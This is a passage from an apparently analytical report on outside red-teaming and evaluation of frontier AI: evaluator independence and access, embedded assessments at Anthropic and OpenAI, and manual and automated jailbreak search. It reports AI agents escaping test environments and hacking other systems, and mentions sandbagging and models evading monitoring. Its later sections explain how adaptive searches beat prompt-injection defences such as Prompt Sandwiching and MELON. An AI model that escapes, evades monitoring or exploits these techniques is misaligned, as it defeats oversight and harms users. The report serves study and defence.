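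Kennedy and colleagues conclude that most countries could adopt this approach, and that it would help small companies that can't afford a red team. But they publish no count of successful attacks and no comparison with professionals working on the same systems. The exercises show that a public body can recruit several hundred volunteers and turn the best of them into a team. It is still unknown whether such a team finds problems that an in-house team misses.

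The qualifying round may be the part most worth copying. In Anthropic's 2022 study, a small minority of the crowdworkers produced most of the attacks, so effort varies widely within a crowd, and talent probably does too. A cheap first round lets an organiser spend its money on the people who turn out to be good at red-teaming.

### The strain on testers

Recruiting more testers also exposes more people to unpleasant material. Someone who checks whether a model will encourage suicide or write racist abuse has to read what it produces, and often has to think up the request too. In this respect the job resembles content moderation, which has a long record of causing psychological injury.

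Developers have acknowledged the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red-teamers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing output, and they recommend letting testers step away and providing mental-health support. Ahmad and colleagues add informed consent and fair pay. In the 2022 Anthropic study, Ganguli and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about the content and encouraged them to pick topics they could tolerate. Most of those workers reported enjoying the task. That is mildly reassuring, but workers who disliked the task could leave, and the study used a text-only chatbot. The finding may not hold for testers who spend months on violent images or on conversations with simulated suicidal users.

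The commissioner can deal with much of this in the written plan. Testers should know the subject before they sign up and be able to refuse a topic without losing pay. Software can sort the obvious cases, so that people read only the doubtful ones. Bounty hunters are the hardest to protect, because they work alone at home and have no employer to notice if something is wrong.

### How independent the outsiders are

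Outside evaluators disagree about whether to take a developer's money. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result, but some assessors decline. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, Apollo Research asks clients for a fair market price because it believes a healthy evaluation industry should resemble older, established ones. Apollo refuses fees that depend on its findings, and it won't accept grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

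METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It relies on donors including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and sell use of their models.

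Neither arrangement removes the conflict of interest. A fee that doesn't depend on the result stops a developer from buying a good report, but the evaluator may still want to be hired again. Donations avoid this problem, but the donors' wealth may come from AI. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, supports Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face breach and is funded by a $36 million grant. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's next wave of funding depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer could therefore still have a budget that depends on the developer's share price.

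Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators such as METR employee-like access to the company and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In September 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argued that the comparison fails because METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss.

The charge that METR is too close to AI companies starts with METR's own disclosures. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from the audit. He also points to METR's links to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its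 president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees used to hold senior posts at Coefficient. Gyges acknowledges that METR has mostly cut its financial tie to Coefficient, but says it recently received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He suspects that the donor always meant the money for METR, but concedes that he can't prove it.

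METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges thinks only a handful of the 35 evaluate models. He considers the free tokens a form of income. Anthropic could also expel METR at any time, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

METR had disclaimed part of this role long before, writing in a 2024 statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was an informal pilot under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, it lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release. METR added that its priority was to develop methods that governments or other auditors could use.

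Some of those limits have since loosened, and METR now publishes reviews that criticise its hosts. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed at the top that Anthropic had removed from it most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR would probably have done neither if it were merely protecting its friends.

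The complaint about staffing is also weaker than it looks. METR lists 27 technical staff, although some of them work on research rather than on particular companies, and one person needed only three weeks to find new holes in Anthropic's monitoring. But Amodei described a much larger job, verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments. That is an audit in the ordinary sense, and 35 people could do it only by sampling.

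Gyges's strongest point is that METR lacks authority. METR can publish criticism, but it can't compel Anthropic to hand over a document or delay a release, and no conflict-of-interest policy changes that. He also proposes that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which would cost little and pose little risk to METR.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by someone who fears that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, argues that the work of METR, Apollo and UK AISI has ended up helping the AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. Few people have the right skills, and many of them have known each other for years,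 so a commissioner who insisted on evaluators with no ties might find nobody competent.

Asking every tester to disclose the same things is more practical. They should all say who gives them money or tokens, which of their staff have worked for the developer or hope to, and who can end the arrangement. Using two testers helps most when they depend on different people. METR's donors include UK AISI, for example, so favourable reports from both are worth somewhat less than favourable reports from two unconnected testers.

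## Agreeing access and the right to publish

The ten people testing the 40-hour claim need only ordinary customer accounts, because they are imitating customers. To find out whether the assistant could plan a break-in if its safeguards failed, or whether anyone at the company would notice if it tampered with its own monitoring, evaluators need access that only the developer can give them. In return, the developer will usually want secrecy and some say over the report. Both sides should agree on these terms before testing starts, because an evaluator who has just found something embarrassing is in a weak position to negotiate the right to publish it.

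### What evaluators can learn from each kind of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to a model from information about it and from the time allowed for testing. Evaluators with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access gives them a partial view of the model's internals, or lets them retrain it on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect and alter all of the internals.

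An evaluator using the public interface sees what a customer would see. That is enough to find jailbreaks, but limits on requests may leave too few results for reliable statistics. An evaluator who also gets a helpful-only version of the model with the filters off can run the same tasks on both versions and see how much protection the safeguards add.

Reasoning traces help explain a failure. If the model works out the right answer in its chain of thought and then gives a wrong one, the evaluator has evidence of sandbagging that the answer alone would not provide. Training checkpoints help show when a problem arose. If one checkpoint deceives users and the one before it didn't, the behavior probably emerged between them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues count all of this as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only what the model writes. So "black-box access" in a published report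 could mean anything from a customer's account to a helpful-only model with visible reasoning.

At the grey-box level, evaluators may get log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact reply without sampling, by feeding it in and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Fine-tuning lets evaluators check whether a model still has an ability that safety training suppressed.

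White-box evaluators can also read the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a prompt) and the gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output. An attacker can use gradients to calculate what to change next instead of guessing. Evaluators can also alter the activations directly, which can uncover dangerous abilities that prompting missed. The developer doesn't have to hand over the weights for any of this, because evaluators can send their experiments to the developer's servers or work in its offices.

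Documents help evaluators decide where to look. A list of the assistant's filters is useful, but the thresholds at which they trigger are more useful for finding gaps. With full records of the developer's red-teaming, evaluators can check whether it missed something or left an awkward result out of its public report. Some evaluators get much less. METR once received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Access to staff also helps, because they can explain what a document means and mention problems that nobody wrote down.

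Evaluators need time to use this access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

### What counts as "appropriate" access in the EU

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". It doesn't specify what any of these involves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues match each phrase to an access level they define themselves.

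| Level | What evaluators get | Phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | "The state of the art" | A release with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | "More innovative" | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the evaluation's results |

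This is the researchers' interpretation and doesn't bind the European Commission. Under their reading, "best practice" oddly means the least access of the three, so a developer could truthfully claim to meet this standard by letting evaluators query the model and giving them a few documents. The Code is more exact about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, about four times what the Claude Sonnet evaluators had.

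### Why testing the final checkpoint isn't enough

Until recently, most outside evaluators received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that testing this late misses some of the most serious risks, because developers use models internally long before releasing them. Before outsiders had tested it, a misaligned model might already have done harm by running unmonitored copies of itself or corrupting the training of its successor.

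Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. An evaluator with access only to the model can't tell whether the company monitors every internal use of it, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Apollo is also concerned about evaluation awareness. A model that detects a final pre-release test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so evaluators need records of how it behaved outside that test.

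Apollo wants to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence supports the conclusion on the first two points. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring in March found vulnerabilities that no test of a released model could have revealed. The argument is weaker for claims about safeguards on a finished product, such as the 40-hour claim.

Working inside the company doesn't guarantee enough access either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach from inside OpenAI. They had six days on site and couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

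Wider access makes it harder for a developer to keep secrets. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and evaluators working in the developer's office come across information they weren't looking for. An evaluator who works for several developers may also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. This is a reasonable worry, since METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers may also fear that evaluators will uncover misconduct and create legal trouble, although the public has little reason to sympathise with that objection.

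Embedding evaluators can improve security, because the most sensitive material stays on the developer's premises. With remote access, the evaluator has to protect that material, and evaluators are targets too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March.

The developer's staff must also spend time arranging and supervising the work, and a 20-day evaluation may delay a release. If the developer keeps changing the model during those 20 days, evaluators may test a different version from the one released. A standard contract and one employee to handle requests would save staff some of this time.

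These drawbacks justify limiting evaluators to the access their question requires, though none justifies keeping them out altogether. Someone testing internal monitoring needs the monitoring logs and a way to run attacks, but probably doesn't need to know how the next model will be trained.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's promise of employee-like access. The agreements that followed differ a good deal.

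| Arrangement | People and time | What they examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, in what Amodei promised would be an ongoing arrangement | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
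| METR at OpenAI | A first phase, with a further assessment of monitoring planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
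| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of specialists in model internals | Problems that arise during training runs | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes some findings |

METR's staff at Anthropic work in the company's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. This matters as much as the access, because a veto would let Anthropic block a review like the critical one in May, in which METR objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey that the company had used as evidence of low risk. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

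At OpenAI, the scope of each assessment is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, including whether training gives models a reason to subvert controls and whether they have done so during internal use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's terms, under which METR sets its own priorities but only within one training run. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI. That description seems fair, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

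Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of what happens when the two sides disagree about access. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and has an oversight role. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the full report without redactions, so at least one body outside the company's management will know what OpenAI withheld. Transluce plans to publish a record of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

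OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is sensible for people who will see secrets, but OpenAI could use it to exclude a known critic, so Transluce should report any rejection. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols. Anthropic's rule is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it pays Accenture for embedded work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic admits pooled or government funding would be better.

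OpenAI can ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems first. If the finding is a working jailbreak, a delay protects the public. But publishing a finding that OpenAI fails to review its own alarms would give most attackers little help and might hasten the repair. A contract should therefore set a maximum delay, after which the evaluator can publish without asking.

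### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics argue that OpenAI's pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee contacts Apollo and OpenAI hasn't approved that employee in advance, Apollo must involve the company before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

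OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides may be describing the pilot accurately, but the critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a September agreement among AI companies, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. The agreements could still produce valuable findings, particularly Apollo's, since six people can investigate a lot in four months. Transluce expects broader access for a second assessment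 in early 2027.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose a higher standard, in which evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work and developers give a reason for every refusal. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The quarterly reports would help with the second problem, because readers could see which recommendations the developer had ignored.

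### Who controls what evaluators publish

The autumn agreements let evaluators explain much more than earlier contracts did. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under these terms, testers may use their results for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI says it checks publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality.

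These contracts define "Confidential Information" broadly. It covers the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released, and any work a tester creates or discovers by using one. Unreleased models include individual versions and snapshots. So if a tester found a dangerous behaviour in an early checkpoint and OpenAI later released a different version, the finding could still be confidential. The same would apply to findings from a helpful-only version, which OpenAI would be unlikely ever to release.

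Even the terms of the agreement were confidential, so a tester would have needed permission to tell readers about the restrictions. One excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations two years after disclosure, but trade secrets remain protected as long as they are secret. The excerpts are illustrative, and individual contracts may differ. A broad definition of confidential information can leave very little to publish, so anyone negotiating an agreement should read that definition before the clause that grants the right to publish.

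OpenAI approved several detailed reports under such terms. METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions or tone.

The arrangements had changed by early 2026. Each of the four developers covered in METR's report on internal agents approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR (2026) also began to assess redactions publicly. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR read the unredacted original and considered, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether the stated reasons were good. This helps readers who can't see the redacted text themselves.

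### What readers could check in METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much still depends on trust. METR was estimating how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research, so this wasn't a red-team exercise, but a red team relying on confidential logs would depend on trust in the same way. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

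Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or three wouldn't have surprised them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed so much of the evidence because the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

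Readers can still examine the benchmark analysis. Anthropic combines results from many tests into one score, using its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. In METR's main analysis, this score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So on the benchmark evidence alone, Anthropic might hardly have accelerated or might have nearly tripled its pace. Much of the case for "about twice" rests on other evidence, some of which readers can't see.

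Readers can also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. The public version, released in August, said that AI was accelerating the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR disclosed that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with these figures, but "about two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

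Some of the weaker evidence is also public. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this figure as very loose evidence. That caution gives readers some reason to trust how METR handled the hidden evidence, because an evaluator that was careless or wanted a dramatic result might have made the figure its headline.

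Because of the redactions, outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read the same documents and reached a different figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If faster AI development is dangerous, the second concern is a legitimate reason to redact.

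Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September against relying on opaque judgement. The science of loss-of-control risk has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, so researchers can't develop safety standards unless they can argue over the evidence. Two changes would help without revealing much to competitors. Anthropic could show the redacted material to a second evaluator with no ties to METR, and agree to publish it after a fixed period, once most of it had lost its commercial value.

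### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

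The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide between these accounts. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish a leak, but it can also call an unwelcome conversation a leak. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions. A list of approved employees gives the people on it some protection but lets the company choose who speaks. A better agreement would state which subjects any employee may discuss with evaluators, bar the company from punishing anyone who keeps to them, and send disputes to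 someone outside the employee's chain of command.

### Access that a developer can't refuse

All the arrangements so far depend on the developer's consent, but governments have begun to change this. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite SB 315, an Illinois law that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. The developer still chooses and hires the auditor, so the law does not fully guarantee the auditor's independence.

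Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer can therefore no longer prevent an outside evaluation simply by refusing to sign a contract, although the Commission still needs people skilled enough to carry one out.

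The first test of these powers may come soon. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. But The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could demand access to the models customers use but not to the internal tests from which the agents escaped.

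## Searching for failures by hand and by machine

Each of the ten people testing the 40-hour claim starts with a few accounts, $2,000 and an assistant that refuses to help with a break-in. They can write requests by hand and revise the ones that fail, or write software that does this thousands of times. In late 2025 the best evidence still suggested that people were better at this than software. Since then an AI attacker has beaten human contestants on at least one test, although experts keep finding jailbreaks in systems that developers have also searched by machine.

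### How an expert searches by hand

An expert tester usually starts with a guess about why a safeguard might fail, for example that the assistant's filter judges each reply separately and would miss a harmful task spread over several. To check the guess, the tester keeps the task the same and changes one thing at a time, such as the length of the conversation or the language. The tester then builds on any change that produces a fuller answer. If a dozen variations make no difference, the guess was probably wrong.

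Testers should log failed attempts as well as successful ones, including the time spent on each and whether any refusal came from the model or a filter. Without the failed attempts, nobody can tell how hard the safeguard was to beat. Testers should also repeat any attempt that works, since the model may have complied by chance.

This is harder with a finished product, because testers often can't tell which layer of protection caused a refusal. According to OpenAI's account of its work with UK AISI on biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI switched off selected protections during testing so that the institute's team could probe parts of the system separately. It also let the team read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The team, which included jailbreakers and biosecurity specialists, used what it learned about the system's design to create attacks.

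Expert testing is slow and may get harder to staff. OpenAI warned in 2024 that as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

### What crowds and prizes add

A crowd tries more ideas than a small team can, but its members may spend little time on each. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a competition that was then the largest public example of crowd red-teaming. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers.

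Each model played an agent in 44 simulated settings, with mock tools and a policy to follow. In one, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14 and had to refuse to buy a gun. Contestants could talk to the agent directly or, in some settings, plant instructions in data that it would read. They didn't know which model they faced. The organisers added new scenarios each week and divided $171,800 in prizes among people who broke the most agents, or broke them fastest or first. AI judges ruled on each attempt, and government experts were available to settle appeals.

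The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the organisers targeted. Instructions planted in material the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct conversation. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Anyone commissioning a test of an agent should therefore let testers tamper with what it reads.

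The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, including two that hadn't taken part. Most models violated nearly all the policies within 10 to 100 attempts per behaviour. More capable models were not consistently harder to break. All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

The 62,000 successful attacks represent a smaller number of separate flaws. When the organisers compared the wording of successful attacks, they found clusters of nearly identical texts that worked on several models and for several goals. One template, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded on 58% of the behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. A prize for the total number of breaks gives contestants a reason to reuse attacks that work.

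Gray Swan now holds such contests regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection, lists six rounds of a competition on planted instructions, held between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty, which Reflection co-sponsors, for attacks on agents in the harnesses that customers use. A single contest goes out of date within months, so it helps to hold repeated rounds that can include newly released models.

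### How automated search works

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attacks as a loop with four steps. The program proposes candidate inputs, scores them by how close each came to producing the forbidden behaviour, selects the most promising, and updates its method of proposing new ones. It repeats these steps until an input works or the budget runs out. A person revising prompts by hand follows the same loop more slowly.

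Scoring is the hardest step to automate. If the score shows only that every early candidate failed, it doesn't separate near misses from hopeless attempts, and the search amounts to random guessing. In one of their attacks, Nasr and colleagues used a separate model to comment on the target's response and rate the attempt from 1 to 10.

The researchers divide attacks into four families, which differ mainly in how they propose the next candidate.

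A gradient-based attack uses the target's gradients to choose each change to the input. This works very well on images, because a program can make a pixel slightly darker. Words have no such in-between values, so the change the attack calculates may not correspond to any real text. Nasr and colleagues consider current versions for text unreliable and generally recommend the other three families.

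In attacks that use reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model. It sends a candidate input, receives the response and a score, and tries again. Training adjusts the attacker's weights to favour inputs that scored well. Against one defence, the attacker made no progress at first, then found by chance a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack.

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of past attempts and uses a language model to rewrite the better ones based on their scores, without changing the attacker model's weights. Tree search is similar, but it branches out from a promising attempt and drops the unpromising branches.

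In human-guided attacks, people do the proposing and selecting, often with software to run and score their attempts.

| Family | Access needed | Computation or labour |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | White-box | A standard version makes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce 20 tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | The target's replies; log-probabilities help with scoring | 32 sessions of five attempts for each task, plus the cost of training the attacker |
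| Evolutionary or tree search | The target's replies; a filter's confidence score helps | Up to 800 queries per task, though progress usually stalls after 100 to 200 |
| Human-guided | An ordinary interface | Little computing but many hours; Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes |

The people testing the 40-hour claim can't use gradients on the assistant, because customers don't have its weights. They could develop a gradient-based attack on a model with public weights and hope it also works on the assistant, but *GPT-Red* notes that such attacks often transfer badly. Evolutionary search would suit them better, since 800 queries might fit within the $2,000 budget. They would have to run it carefully, because hundreds of suspicious requests from one account could get that account suspended.

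### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and revises the attack until it gets through. Researchers who publish a defence often use an easier test, replaying a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how much difference this made. They took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each one.

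| Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: 95% or more; RPO: 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: 90% or more; PIGuard: 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

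Replaying a fixed list of attacks beat MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the evolutionary search beat it 96%. Another defense, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. The search got around this by presenting the malicious task as something the agent had to do before it could carry out the request.

MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one in the second run. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON flags them as caused by planted instructions. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that take effect only in the first run. Even without that knowledge, the search found some such instructions by chance. A defence that depends on a secret design is therefore weak, because a paper, a former employee or enough trial and error can reveal the design.

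The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and 40 challenges. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted.

This comparison somewhat favors the people, because hundreds of them may have tried a given scenario, while the search got one run of up to 800 queries with no restarts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The search was therefore about as good as a strong individual but much worse than a large group.

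Nasr and colleagues tested most defences on the benchmarks their inventors had used, with different attacks and sometimes different underlying models, and they warn that the numbers aren't necessarily comparable. The table is therefore not a reliable ranking, even though PIGuard appears to do best. The choice of model alone can reverse the order. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search beat Spotlighting 99% of the time and PIGuard 71% of the time, but on GPT-5 Mini the rates were 47% and 49%.

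A defence can also look strong because it stops the agent from working. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. Some of PIGuard's resistance to attacks may come from blocking text that the agent needed.

The study doesn't show that every possible defence fails. The team left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data, because planted instructions couldn't have changed the plan in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit fewer kinds of task, since an agent often has to read something before it can choose its next step. The filters that the study broke can still stop careless attackers, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer shouldn't cite a near-zero success rate for old attacks as evidence that a skilled attacker would fail.

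### Anthropic's bounty for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic tested one of its own defences against people with a strong reason to adapt their attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters read both the user's input and the model's reply, and can cut off the reply partway through. To train them, the team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution, and had a language model generate examples from it.

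Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and a universal jailbreak, a single trick that extracts all ten answers, could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic chose this target because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so a trick that extracts only one answer matters much less.

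The team estimated from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the team required a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's, the best attempt got six answers. One report appeared to succeed, but the team traced the result to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged the reply.

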